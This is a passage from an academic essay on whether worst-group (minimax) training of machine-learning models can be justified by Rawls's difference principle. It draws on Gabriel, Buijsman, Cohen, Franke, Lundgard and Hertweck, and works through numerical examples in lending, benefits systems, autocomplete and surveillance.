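- The practice is needed to maintain background justice, meaning the conditions under which people's separate choices don't add up to inequalities that threaten their equal standing.
- The practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's chances in life.

Credit scoring illustrates both. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who observes that an engineer doesn't change a bridge by studying it, whereas a lender that labels someone a risk and charges them more makes them more likely to default. The score affects the person's opportunities, which affect their next score. When many lenders do this, they can widen the gap between rich and poor even if each score is reasonable on its own.

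Gabriel thinks the difference principle sets a demanding standard for systems like these. A system that makes the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms fails that standard, however much money or time it saves. The system must also make the worst off as well off as possible compared with alternative designs, so improving on the status quo isn't enough.

This covers the benefits agency and probably the bank. It doesn't cover the phone keyboard, which neither profoundly affects people's prospects nor helps maintain background justice. Gabriel thinks many search engines and recommendation systems affect people profoundly enough, since they influence what people believe and want, but he is unsure whether they help maintain background justice and calls the case for including them "somewhat inconclusive". Systems outside the basic structure still have to be compatible with just institutions.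 For example, Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he held that their organization must not deprive citizens of a fair chance to influence politics.

Gabriel's argument is the best case for applying Rawls to an actual model, but it does not lead directly to minimax training, because he wants to compare whole system designs. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag possible fraud, and stops payments to flagged claimants while an official checks the claim. The model wrongly flags 2 percent of claimants with steady work and 4 percent of those with irregular work. Worst-group training might reduce the 4 percent to 3 percent. If the agency instead kept paying people during the check, a wrong flag would do much less harm to anyone, at either error rate. An agency that wanted to do the most for the least advantaged would change the payment rule first.

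Much of what Gabriel derives from Rawls consists of rules about such systems. People who deploy them in public roles should have a public justification, because an organization's private goals are not sufficient. They should test the systems before deployment and explain their performance in nontechnical language, so that citizens can debate it. An agency could follow all of these rules with a model it trained by ERM. Worst-group training follows from his standard only if the group with the highest loss is also the least advantaged and no other change to the system would help that group more.

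### Firms that distribute benefits and harms

Buijsman goes further and would apply the difference principle to companies as well. He grants that Rawls was describing a just society and that companies may feel no need to follow Rawls's principles. But companies are part of society, he argues, and a society can't realize the principles if only its government follows them. Concern for the worst off should therefore guide everyone who makes decisions about benefits and harms, within practical limits. He wouldn't expect a bank to repair unequal schooling, for example, though he would praise it for trying.

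Rawls's answer is that taxes and public services are supposed to look after the worst off so that companies don't have to. But in a country where they fall well short, a bank can hardly say that someone else is looking after the worst off. Buijsman's reply is therefore stronger for existing societies than for the ideal one Rawls describes.

In his main case, Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on mortgage application data, found that it amplified an existing bias against black applicants, and then trained a fairer one.

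| | Original model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Their average loan | $258,280 | $163,820 |
| Difference in approval rates | 17.4 points | 1.46 points |

The overall false positive rate rose by 362 percent. In lending, a false positive is a loan to somebody who can't afford it, so many of the newly approved borrowers may have ended up in debt they couldn't repay. Buijsman thinks neither the smaller gap in approvals nor the smaller average loan decides which model is fairer. What matters is whether black applicants as a group end up better off in the long run, counting both the affordable loans and the defaults. If they do, the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. If they don't, the more accurate model is the fairer one. (He adds that the bank must stay solvent, because a bankrupt bank does not help the worst off.)

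Buijsman also uses the principle to choose between fairness measures, by looking for the kind of error that most affects people's welfare. In lending, that is probably the false positive. In lung cancer diagnosis, he expects it to be the false negative, as long as doctors confirm positive results before treatment, because a patient whose cancer the model misses may lose months.

He then considers whether the worst off in the hospital are the sickest patients or the people who are worst off in society generally, and he thinks the second answer fits Rawls better. His proposal therefore differs from the worst-group objective, which identifies the worst off by their high loss. The group with the highest loss, such as blond men in Sagawa and colleagues' photographs, need not be the least advantaged in society.

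Buijsman's argument applies however low the stakes are, since even a keyboard company distributes benefits and harms. But those harms are so small that welfare comparisons would rarely favor one model strongly. Where the stakes are higher, Buijsman gives developers a way to evaluate finished models by their effects on a disadvantaged group. This evaluation is compatible with minimax training and several other methods.

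### A parallel dispute about private law

Legal philosophers have a similar disagreement about private law, which covers property, contracts and compensation for injuries (torts). Freeman reports that Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana have long argued that the difference principle should determine the content of all three. Freeman and Samuel Scheffler have defended similar positions.

Contract law is a difficult case for Rawls because it governs dealings between private parties, which he wanted to leave fairly free, but also affects everybody's prospects. A bank's lending model raises a similar difficulty. A private company uses it to decide one application at a time, but the decisions of all banks together determine who can buy a home. If contract law belongs to the basic structure, the general use of lending models seems to belong there too.

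The parallel also helps show what inclusion would mean in practice. If the difference principle does apply to contract law, a legislature would choose the rules that work out best for the least advantaged as part of the whole system. A judge would still apply those rules in a particular case, even when the poorer party loses, and a shopkeeper could still set prices to make a profit.

For lending, the equivalent is a law that covers every lender. It might set a maximum error rate for each group, or give refused applicants a right to a human review. Each bank could then train its model however it liked within those limits, as the shopkeeper does. A law could conceivably require minimax training, but someone would have to show that this helps the least advantaged more than other possible laws would. An industry-wide rule also has a practical advantage over one bank acting alone, because borrowers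 who lose out under that bank's policy could otherwise move to a competitor.

### Rejecting the restriction

The most radical reply is that Rawls was wrong to limit the principle to institutions. G. A. Cohen argued this in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), starting from the usual defense of high pay, which Barsotti and Koçer applied to surgeons. The extra pay helps patients only because surgeons would do less work without it. If surgeons themselves believed in the difference principle, Cohen argued, they would do the same work for less pay and leave more for the worst off.

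Cohen also argued that Rawls's reason for making institutions his subject, their profound effects on people's lives, applies to customs and everyday choices. For example, the way couples divide housework has profound effects, though no law requires it. Someone who cares about effects therefore seems to have no good reason to consider only laws and institutions.

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), Liam Murphy similarly denied that there are two sets of fundamental principles, one for institutions and another for people. If the underlying concern is how badly some people's lives go, institutions are one means of improving those lives, and people should also use whatever other means work. In an unjust society, a rich person may do more good by giving money to the poor than by campaigning for better institutions.

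Rawls's defenders have replied that justice has to consist of public rules. Andrew Williams argued that people must be able to know what a rule requires of them and whether others are complying with it. It would be hard to check whether a surgeon needs a high salary to keep working. A training objective is easier to check, because a company can publish it and let auditors inspect the results. This defense of restricting Rawls's principle to institutions is therefore weaker for developers than for surgeons.

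If Cohen or Murphy is right, the principle applies to even the smallest deployment, and the keyboard company has to consider the worst off just as the benefits agency does. But the more widely the principle applies, the less it bears on training in particular. A keyboard company that wanted to help the least advantaged could make its product run on old, cheap phones, add a language that other companies ignore, or give away some of its profits. Any of these might help more than reducing the largest group loss. Cohen also thought that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, so even a developer who agrees with him has some room not to put the worst off first.

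### Local justice

A developer can look for principles made for smaller decisions instead of stretching or defending Rawls's principle. The social theorist Jon Elster studied what he called local justice, the principles that particular institutions use to distribute particular goods. Michelson thinks Elster's questions are much closer to machine learning than Rawls's are. Elster's questions include which workers a firm should hire, which prisoners a parole board should release, and who should get scarce consumer goods. Michelson also draws on Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different areas of life have different principles.

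In the *Restatement*, Rawls says that the principles for the basic structure limit the principles of local justice but don't fully determine them. For instance, a hospital may not turn people away because of their religion, but it can choose between treating the sickest patients first and treating those who would gain the most.

Michelson's own procedure is to identify the area of life, list several harms that could arise there, and only then choose a metric for one of them. He applies it to pricing algorithms, which might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the companies that use them. The metric, which he takes from economists, compares the average profit per firm in a simulation, $\bar{\pi}$, with the profits under competition, $\pi^N$, and under monopoly, $\pi^M$:

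$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

If firms would earn 10 under competition and 30 under monopoly, and the algorithms earn 24, then $\Delta$ is 0.7. The formula doesn't compare groups because every customer overpays. Michelson complains that standard fairness metrics would miss this harm because they measure gaps between groups. That complaint doesn't apply to the worst-group objective, which depends on how badly people do rather than on the gap between them. But the example shows how a developer can justify a metric by the specific harm involved, without a general theory of justice.

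Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, also build on Elster. They separate an algorithm's prediction from an institution's use of that prediction to allocate something, two steps that fairness research often treats as one. They use "fairness" for a property of the prediction algorithm and "justice" for a property of the allocation principle, which is just if it approximates a well-justified principle of distributive justice.

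Suppose a clinic has one scan left this week. A model puts patient X's chance of lung cancer at 60 percent and patient Y's at 30 percent, but Y would gain far more from early treatment. The clinic would scan X if it went by risk of disease, but might scan Y if it went by expected benefit. Retraining the model can't settle which principle is right, because both use the same predictions. If Kuppler and colleagues are right, a theory of distributive justice like Rawls's applies to the clinic's choice of principle, and calling the training objective "Rawlsian" applies the theory to the wrong step.

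The separation works well for scans, loans and parole, but less well for autocomplete and speech recognition, where the prediction is itself the benefit and nothing else is allocated on the basis of it. Here a principle of local justice would have to specify directly how good the predictions should be for each group. That principle might well be the worst-group objective, or the lowest average loss with a ceiling on each group's loss. The argument for either would have to rest on facts about typing and speech, such as how much people depend on the service and whether they have an alternative.

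### Fair models that add up badly

Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that satisfying the difference principle in each separate decision doesn't guarantee that a society satisfies it overall. This is a further difficulty for anyone who wants to apply the principle model by model. In his view, many proposals for Rawlsian algorithms rely on the unstated assumption that there is such a guarantee.

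An example with two models and two groups shows the problem. Each developer can choose a loss of 0.20 for both groups or unequal losses, which are 0.05 for group A and 0.25 for group B in the first model and the reverse in the second.

| Choice | Total loss for group A | Total loss for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal losses in both models | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Unequal losses in both models | 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 |

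Each developer who uses the worst-group objective chooses equal losses, because 0.20 is less than 0.25. Each group then has a total loss of 0.40 across the two models. Both groups would have had 0.30 if both developers had chosen unequal losses, but each of those choices is worse under the worst-group objective when its model is judged alone.

(The example assumes that the same people use both models and that losses from the two can be added, which would make little sense for a mortgage and a misspelled word.)

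Rawls's own version of the principle avoids this problem because it applies to the total income of the least advantaged, wages plus transfers, which should be as high as it can be over the long run. He was willing to let markets set wages, even though those wages may be very low. A tax or a labor market therefore doesn't have to satisfy the principle by itself. Neither does Gabriel's benefits system, so being part of the basic structure isn't enough to make minimax the right objective for a model.

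Whether the example favors ERM depends on the sizes of the groups. If they are equally large, two ERM developers both choose the unequal pair, which has an average loss of 0.15, and so reach the better outcome without any concern for the worst off. If B is less than a quarter of the population, the first developer still chooses the unequal pair, but the second prefers equal losses because the unequal pair is bad for the large group A. B's total loss is then 0.45, which is worse than under minimax, so the example gives no reason to return to average training when B is a small minority.

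A defender of local maximin could make the weaker claim that decisions which each satisfy the principle will probably satisfy it together. Whether this is true depends on how disadvantages are spread across models. It is false, for example, when many models have the same two options and a coin toss in each one determines which group would have the higher loss under the unequal pair. A group's higher losses in some models then tend to be offset by its lower losses in others. With ten models, choosing the unequal pair every time leaves the worse-off group with a lower total loss than choosing equal losses in about 89 percent of cases. With thirty models, the figure is more than 99 percent.

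Disadvantage is not usually a coin toss, however. People whose dialect is rare in one company's data are likely to be rare in another's. If $q$ is the chance that B is the group with the higher loss, B's expected loss from an unequal pair is

$$0.25\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.20\,q$$

This is more than 0.20 when $q$ is above 0.75. If B would be the worse-off group in more than three quarters of the models, equal losses are also better for B in total, and the developers who chose the worst-group objective were right to use it. The weaker claim is therefore an empirical claim about particular groups and services. It is most plausible for groups that nearly every system serves badly, which are the groups that writers on fairness mostly have in mind.

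*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness, What Will?* (December 2024) responds to Franke's article in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*. It uses examples and simulations to argue that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more to reduce inequality, and calls for collective action on broader patterns of distribution. The response extends Franke's argument more than it opposes it, since Rawls had in mind institutions such as taxes and transfers.

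Gabriel would accept the taxes but not as a replacement for better systems. He argues that redistribution misses earlier chances to prevent inequality and can't repair some losses, such as damage to people's self-respect. He seems right about some harms. A transfer can largely make up for a loan on worse terms, but money isn't enough for a person kept in jail because of a risk score. For such harms, somebody has to change the model or stop using it.

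Buijsman's way of identifying the worst off would also change the result. If B is the poorer group in society and every developer minimizes B's loss, the first developer chooses equal losses and the second chooses the unequal pair. B's total loss is then 0.25, lower than under either of the other policies. This rule works when applied to each model separately, because reducing B's loss in each one also reduces B's total. It remains the right rule for someone who accepts the difference principle as long as B is still the worse-off group when everything else is counted, including A's total loss of 0.45.

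But it is no longer the worst-group objective, because in the second model it selects losses of 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B when both groups could have had 0.20. To follow it, developers also need to know which group is worse off in life as a whole, which they can't learn from their own models' losses.

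## Prediction error, primary goods and who counts as worst off

A model's losses measure only how well it predicts, so a developer can't use them to tell which group is worse off in life. The worst-group objective nevertheless uses prediction error in place of Rawls's primary goods, and the group with the highest error in place of the least advantaged. A benefits agency that trains a minimax model and calls it Rawlsian makes both substitutions, even though Gabriel would count the agency as part of the basic structure.

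### Measure and rule

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, divides any principle for distributing benefits or burdens into a measure, which is what people receive, and a rule, which is how to spread it among them. "Equal incomes" and "equal predictive accuracy" have the same rule, equality, but different measures. Machine-learning researchers usually call the combination of measure and rule a fairness metric, which makes it easy to argue about the rule and take the measure for granted.

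Most of the minimax literature takes only the maximin rule from Rawls's difference principle and leaves out his measure, primary goods. Its papers compare maximin with two other rules, parity and the plain average, but nearly all of them use loss or accuracy as the measure.

Lundgard argues that accuracy resembles a resource, something people can possess or use, though he isn't sure it literally is one. Like income, accuracy is a single number that anybody can use to rank groups, and it is a means to other things people want. He considers accuracy closer to a simple count of income and wealth than to Rawls's much broader list of primary goods.

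A developer needs a single number for each group to rank the groups and find the lowest one. Lundgard reports that Martha Nussbaum, a critic of primary goods, and Thomas Pogge, a defender, agree that Rawls's difference principle also needs a complete ranking of positions. Nussbaum objects that Rawls gets his ranking from income and wealth alone. So Rawls simplifies too, but money is useful for almost any plan of life, while accurate autocomplete helps with the much narrower task of typing.

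### When a group may not want more accuracy

Lundgard's main case is the autocomplete study by Hashimoto and colleagues. He says speakers of African-American English might welcome better suggestions in their dialect, since phones often flag its words as misspelled, or might find them insulting. Some people use a dialect partly to resist the dominant language and to show solidarity with each other, so fluent suggestions could seem to appropriate the dialect or to stereotype the person typing.

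Accuracy would be the same in either case. The study can't show which reaction is more common, because the researchers did not recruit speakers of the dialect. Lundgard has no survey of speakers either, so the unwelcome phone is only a possibility. But a developer who relies on accuracy alone couldn't tell if speakers did find the phone unwelcome.

Face recognition is a stronger case, which Lundgard mentions in passing. These systems can be highly inaccurate for minorities, but the police may use them to watch people whom they already watch more than others. Suppose a city's cameras fail to identify 30 percent of passers-by in a minority neighborhood and 5 percent elsewhere. If a new model lowers the 30 percent to 10, the worst-group objective counts this as a gain for the neighborhood. The residents may see it as more surveillance. (They would certainly want fewer errors of another sort,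 where the system mistakes an innocent person for a suspect.)

Lundgard also discusses online hiring, where platforms send timed tests to promising candidates. A platform might send more tests to disabled people to make up for past discrimination, but a blind candidate gains nothing from a test that a screen reader can't read. In 2018, 19 percent of disabled adults in the United States had jobs, compared with 66 percent of other adults. A platform that measured progress by the number of tests it sent could report improvement without changing those figures.

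### Sen's objection to primary goods

An older objection to Rawls himself underlies these cases. In a 1979 lecture, Amartya Sen argued that measures such as primary goods cover good things but leave out "what these good things do to human beings". Two people may have equal incomes, but if one uses a wheelchair and the station has no ramp, only the other can take the train to work. Sen and the philosophers who followed him would compare people by their capabilities, which are real opportunities to be and do what they value, such as getting to work, staying healthy or talking with friends.

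Rawls could keep his measure and change the rule, so that the wheelchair user gets more money. Lundgard gives the capability theorists' answer that money often can't remove the barrier. For example, an employer may refuse to adapt the workplace. Compensation can also suggest that disabled people are pitiable, when the problem is the building. A developer who gives more weight to a model's errors on a group is making a similar adjustment, but no weight will make the hiring test readable.

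Rawls's defenders reply that citizens must be able to check whether their institutions are just. Incomes are fairly easy to compare, while capabilities depend on much personal information and vary with the setting. Rawls's defenders also argue that welfare programs can compensate people for disability or unemployment without changing the basic measure. Lundgard accepts that publicity, which requires a measure everyone can read and verify, is in tension with sensitivity to people's different circumstances. Loss meets the publicity requirement well, at least if the developer publishes it.

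He outlines a procedure that might do better on sensitivity. The developer and the people the system affects together choose the relevant capabilities and pick indicators for each. They revise the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, then raise the minimum. For autocomplete, the capabilities might include having an enjoyable conversation and being able to correct or customize the suggestions. He admits this could be slow and expensive, and that people may undervalue opportunities they have never had.

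Lundgard judges that Rawls's theory is "misapplied" in the autocomplete study, and he leaves open whether the theory is also flawed. He thinks that an application with the full list of primary goods and the principles that take priority over the difference principle could have handled his cases better, though he doubts that a messaging app calls for a whole theory of justice.

This verdict doesn't depend on accepting Sen's objection. Someone who thinks Rawls's reasons for choosing primary goods are a good answer to Sen can still object to using loss as a measure, because few people need accurate autocomplete to pursue their aims or act as citizens.

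### When loss can stand in for access

The best defense of using loss as a measure is that it can stand in for access to a service. Suppose a benefits agency answers its phones with a speech recognizer. Callers whom the system misunderstands can't file a claim, and a successful claim brings income, which is a primary good. The agency can defend using loss if it believes that fewer errors mean more people get the income they are entitled to, whether or not accuracy is valuable in itself.

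Whether that is true depends on several facts:

- People in the group want or need the service.
- The model's errors keep them out, rather than its price, its opening hours or the lack of a phone.
- A given loss means roughly the same degree of access in every group.
- The available improvement in loss is large enough to let more people through.

The last condition is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, the losses for groups A and B are 0.05 and 0.40 under Model 1, and 0.10 and 0.20 under Model 2. If callers can complete a claim only when their loss is 0.15 or less, group A gets through under both models and group B under neither. Switching to Model 2 doesn't help anyone to claim. If the limit is 0.20, both groups get through under Model 2, and the worst-group objective selects the right model. (Real callers vary, so the cutoff wouldn't be this sharp.)

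The third condition can fail even if the error rates are accurate, because the same loss can have very different consequences for different people. A caller with a computer can file the claim online after a failed call, but one without internet access may miss a month's rent. The defense therefore works best for an essential service with no good alternative, where someone has compared the error rates with the number of people who get through. It is weak for a phone keyboard, and it fails for the cameras because the residents don't want the service.

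### How Rawls identifies the least advantaged

Even if loss tracks access in every group, the developer still has to decide whose loss matters most. Rawls compares social positions by people's lifetime expectations. He describes the least fortunate as people with poorer family and class origins, natural talents that allow them to fare less well, and worse luck, all "within the normal range".

In practice, Rawls mostly ranks these positions by income and wealth. Otsuka explains that the curve in Rawls's diagram of the difference principle shows the after-tax incomes of a more advantaged and a less advantaged group under different rates of taxation and transfer. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects on this basis to researchers who apply the principle to groups defined by race or gender. Such groups often overlap with income groups, but a face recognizer that works badly for women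 does not make a rich woman one of Rawls's least advantaged.

Silva goes further and argues that Rawls is the wrong guide to racist or sexist outputs, because his theory leaves out the power that some groups have over others. He illustrates this power with a lesson by the schoolteacher Jane Elliott, who told her class that blue-eyed children were better than brown-eyed ones. He imagines that she also moves the brown-eyed children to a back corner, and after some weeks no longer notices when a clever girl there raises her hand. A count of desks and textbooks would not show that the girl is being ignored. But Rawls's list of primary goods includes the social bases of self-respect, which she lacks, so the example is a stronger objection to measures like loss than to the full list.

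Rawls's least advantaged are also a broad group. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that it includes more than the very worst-off individuals and that Rawls gives priority to its members' total or average benefit. Economists usually interpret the difference principle instead as leximin, which compares societies by their single worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst off. *The distribution problem and Rawlsian reasoning* also corrects this reading and adds that the correction makes Rawls's position more plausible, because the person at the very bottom no longer determines the choice.

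The worst-group objective averages the losses within each group, so it is closer to Rawls on this point than a rule that minimizes the largest individual loss.

A broad group needs a boundary, however, and a good one is hard to find. Suppose five people have incomes of 10,000, 19,000, 40,000, 40,000 and 40,000, and the least advantaged are those with less than half the median. The first two qualify, and their average income is 14,500. If the second person's income rises to 21,000, that person leaves the group and its average drops to 10,000, even though nobody has lost anything. Tungodden and Vallentyne show that several plausible definitions end up close to leximin if the resulting ranking must not contain cycles. A boundary that depends on the lowest level, such as twice what the worst-off person has, allows much more trading off within the group.

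Rawls's restriction to the normal range is controversial too. He wanted to postpone cases such as severe disability, which he thought might "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity for people distant from us. Sen answered that Rawls was "overlooking very widespread and real differences" in what people need. A developer who copied the restriction might leave people with speech impairments out of a speech recognizer's data, though they are probably among the people it serves worst.

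### Bad luck in a single case

Insurance shows why Rawls looks at expectations rather than outcomes on one occasion. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 homeowners who insure each other, each has a 2 percent chance of losing $20,000 in a given year. Twenty have a loss, and a claims model wrongly refuses two of their claims. The other 18 claims cost $360,000, so each homeowner pays a premium of $360.

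The two refused members are now $20,360 worse off, but without the insurance they would have lost only $20,000. If "least advantaged" means whoever ends up lowest, then under the difference principle the insurance should be abolished to save these two people $360 each, although 18 others would then lose $20,000 each.

At the start of the year, all members have the same prospects, and the insurance reduces each person's chance of a $20,000 loss from 2 percent to 0.2 percent at the same average cost. No one occupies the social position of "people with a wrongly refused claim" in advance. If the model mostly refuses people who write poor English, those people have worse prospects than the other members, and the insurer should compare their position with everyone else's.

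Developers who define groups partly by outcome face this difficulty. Martinez and colleagues, for instance, grouped intensive-care patients partly by whether they died. There may be good medical reasons to reduce errors on patients who die, but these patients are not a social class, and nobody knows beforehand who belongs to the group.

### An affluent group that is hard to predict

A group can also have a high loss simply because its members are hard to predict. Suppose a bank's app forecasts customers' balances to help them avoid overdrafts. Its affluent customers are consultants who earn large, irregular fees, while its poor customers live on fixed benefits, which makes their balances easy to forecast. The bank can choose between two models.

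| Option | Loss for affluent customers | Loss for poor customers | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The worst-group objective selects X, because its highest group loss is 0.30, compared with 0.32 for Y. A rule that favors the socially worst off selects Y, because the poor customers' loss is a quarter of what it is under X. Choosing X over Y raises the poor customers' loss by 0.15 and lowers the affluent customers' loss by 0.02. An unexpected overdraft is also most serious for the poor.

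The average loss is lower under Y if poor customers are more than about 12 percent of the total. In that case a bank using ERM, with no theory of justice, would do more for its poor customers than a bank using the worst-group objective.

The bank might try to correct for predictability by subtracting the lowest loss that any model could achieve for each group. If those lowest losses are 0.28 for the affluent and 0.04 for the poor, the avoidable losses under X are 0.02 for the affluent and 0.16 for the poor, and under Y they are 0.04 and 0.01. Minimizing the largest avoidable loss therefore selects Y.

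But this correction uses no information about who is poor, so it fails with other numbers. Suppose the limits are 0.04 for the affluent and 0.19 for the poor. The first model has losses of 0.05 for the affluent and 0.25 for the poor, and the second has losses of 0.15 and 0.20. The largest avoidable loss is 0.06 under the first model and 0.11 under the second, so the bank would choose the first, which is worse for the poor.

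For some services, the group with the highest loss is also the least advantaged. Speakers of a minority dialect, for example, may be both poor and badly served. The worst-group objective then favors the same people as Buijsman's rule, which gives priority to people who are worst off in society. This agreement depends on the speakers' circumstances, so a developer has to check for it in each service.

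### Deviations from a just distribution

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argue that researchers have misunderstood what group metrics do. They say that most theories of distributive justice describe an ideal distribution among individuals, which no real system achieves, and that a fairness metric measures whether a system's failures to achieve it fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

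They illustrate the difference with two lists of hourly wages. Each list has wages of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros for six people from two groups with equal talent and motivation. Members of the two groups alternate on the first list, while one group has the three lowest wages on the second. Maximin rates the lists as equally good because the lowest wage in both is 10 euros. The second list still looks unfair, and a developer has to compare the groups to detect that.

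The worst-group objective combines these two tasks by applying a principle about individuals to group averages. Hertweck and her coauthors object that this can hide badly-off people who belong to a well-off group. In the earlier example, one ninth of group A had a loss of 0.90 and the rest had none, so A's average was only half of B's and the worst-group objective would give no weight to the people with the highest losses. Hertweck and her coauthors suggest looking at the worst-off 5 percent of individuals and checking whether members of every group are equally likely to be among them.

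They acknowledge that Rawls is an exception, since he writes about the average expectations of social classes. The objection is also weaker against him because his classes already sort people by their prospects, so fewer badly-off people are hidden among well-off ones than in groups based on dialect or hair color.

If Hertweck and her coauthors are right, B's high loss is a sign of possible bias that the developer should investigate. It doesn't show that B is the least advantaged group. Using group losses this way is sensible and doesn't require claiming that the training objective comes from Rawls.

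### Wrong labels as a false worst-off group

Looking at individuals raises a different problem, because the cases with the highest losses may be mistakes in the data. This problem is most serious when the developer has no group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues warned about such outliers, and Lahoti and colleagues suspected that mislabeled cases explained why DRO did badly on the COMPAS data.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 records consists of 50 with wrong labels, 100 from a badly served minority and 850 others. The developer trains the model to minimize average loss on the tenth of the records with the highest loss, and can improve the current model in either of two ways.

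| Model | Wrong labels (50) | Minority (100) | Others (850) | Average of all | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Better for the minority | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Closer to the wrong labels | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

Both changes lower the average loss by the same amount, so a developer who uses ERM has no preference between them. A developer who trains on the worst tenth prefers the model that has partly learned the wrong answers. The 50 mislabeled people may all have received correct predictions, which the developer counts as errors because the records are wrong. Robust training can therefore prioritize people who were never badly served, while the minority gains nothing.

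Looking only at the worst 5 percent protects against a single strange record, but in this example the worst 5 percent are exactly the 50 mislabeled records. Lahoti and colleagues' method looks for regions of the data with many errors, which helps if the wrong labels are scattered at random, but much less if one office consistently mislabels the same sort of case.

Deleting the records with the highest losses is risky as well. Some may belong to people with unusual voices or rare illnesses, whom the model really serves badly. The developer can't tell these records from those that should be deleted by loss alone, and has to check them by hand or ask the people concerned.

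### People whom the data leave out

A model can affect groups that do not appear in its training data. A bail model is trained on records of defendants, but it also affects their children, the victims of any later crimes, and the taxpayers who pay for the jail. Some of these people may be worse off than many defendants, yet the worst-group objective compares only the groups the developer has listed.

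A developer who wants to imagine a choice behind the veil of ignorance has to decide who is behind it. Rawls doesn't have this difficulty, at least within one society, because his principles are for everyone who lives in it. For bail, it seems odd to include only people who have been arrested. But most residents will never be defendants, so if the veil covers all residents, an error rate for defendants is a poor guide to how the bail system affects most of them.

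People who give up on a service disappear from its data. Suppose half of a speech recognizer's older users have a loss of 0.20 and the other half 0.60, for an average of 0.40. If everyone with the higher loss leaves, the average falls to 0.20. A company that tests on a representative sample of its current users will find that its worst-group loss has halved, although the model hasn't changed and the people it served worst have lost the service.

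A company can also meet the worst-group standard while the gap between groups grows. Suppose an update reduces the loss for young urban users from 0.10 to 0.02 and for older rural users from 0.40 to 0.39. The largest group loss has fallen, so the update counts as an improvement by that standard. But the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.37, and the older users may be more likely to give up on the product because they see how well it works for others.

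Or the company might build only for young English speakers at first, arguing that fast, cheap testing with them will eventually benefit everyone. This sounds like the argument that surgeons' high pay is justified because it helps patients. But the difference principle requires the benefit to reach the least advantaged, and a plan to support other languages later doesn't help anyone if the company never carries it out.

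These practices partly exploit loopholes in the objective that Rawls's theory does not have. For Rawls, cancelling a subscription does not remove someone from the least advantaged group. The widening gap is a harder case, because the difference principle allows it if no other arrangement would be better for the older users. A rule requiring equal losses would forbid the gap, but it would also permit leveling down.

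### What the developer would need to know

To give priority to the people Rawls had in mind, a developer needs information about their lives as well as their losses. Let $s_k$ be the primary goods that members of group $k$ can expect over a lifetime apart from the model's errors, and let $c_k$ be the harm that one unit of loss does to them, in the same units. An objective closer to the difference principle would then be

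$$\max_{\theta} \; \min_k \; \big[\, s_k - c_k R_k(\theta) \,\big]$$

Suppose in the bank example $s_k$ is 10 for affluent customers and 4 for poor ones, and $c_k$ is 1 for both. The poor customers' position is 3.80 under X and 3.95 under Y, while the affluent are above 9 in either case, so the objective selects Y. As long as the gap between the groups is larger than any difference the model can make, the bank only has to minimize the poor customers' loss. It needs to know reliably which group is worse off, but it doesn't need exact values for $s_k$.

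For that, the bank would need data on household income and wealth over several years, along with occupation, education and family background. One year's income is not enough, because a medical student may have less money this year than a retired cleaner but can expect far more over a lifetime. To estimate $c_k$, the bank would also have to find out what its errors lead to, such as overdraft fees or missed rent.

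The bank wouldn't need this information for every customer. If a forecast is wrong for about 20 percent of a group, a random sample of 400 members gives the error rate to within about four percentage points. The sample should come from the population the service is meant for, so that it includes people who left or never joined. The bank could use group losses from this sample to compare finished models, even if it had trained them without any social data.

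People may reasonably refuse to tell a bank about their parents' jobs, and those who agree may not be typical. An outside auditor or a national statistics office could hold the answers and report only each group's loss. The average income of a customer's neighborhood is easier to get, but it hides poor households in rich areas.

Better data about customers would correct the choice of group but not the measure. If the city with the cameras accurately identified its poorest residents and then minimized the system's loss for them, the system would become better at tracking the people the city meant to help.

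## The priority of liberties and fair opportunity

More accurate cameras may also threaten residents' basic liberties by letting a city follow them all day, regardless of which group is worst off. Rawls ranks basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second and the difference principle last, but papers that call worst-group training Rawlsian usually adopt only the difference principle.

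Lundgard objects that the autocomplete study by Hashimoto and colleagues applies the difference principle by itself, which the theory as Rawls stated it doesn't allow. He treats this as a different departure from Rawls than the use of accuracy in place of primary goods. A developer who measured every user's primary goods perfectly would still have skipped the principles of basic liberties and fair opportunity.

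### Rawls's reasons for the order

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would put liberty first partly because any of them may have serious religious or moral convictions. People can't treat such convictions as one good among others, so the parties won't give up any freedom of conscience for more income. Rawls adds that extra income matters less as a society gets richer, and that equal liberties support citizens' self-respect even when their incomes differ. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that this argument had gaps. Rawls later relied more on the claim that citizens need the liberties to develop a sense of justice and an idea of a good life.

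Rawls puts fair opportunity ahead of the difference principle because people shut out of good positions lose both pay and the chance to develop their abilities in demanding work, which he counts as one of the main human goods. They would have a complaint even if the people in those positions made everyone richer. But Rawls was less sure about this priority than about the priority of liberty. In a footnote to the *Restatement*, he mentions the view that strict priority for fair opportunity is too strong, and admits that he doesn't know what is best. The objection to worst-group papers is therefore stronger when it is based on liberties than when it is based on opportunity.

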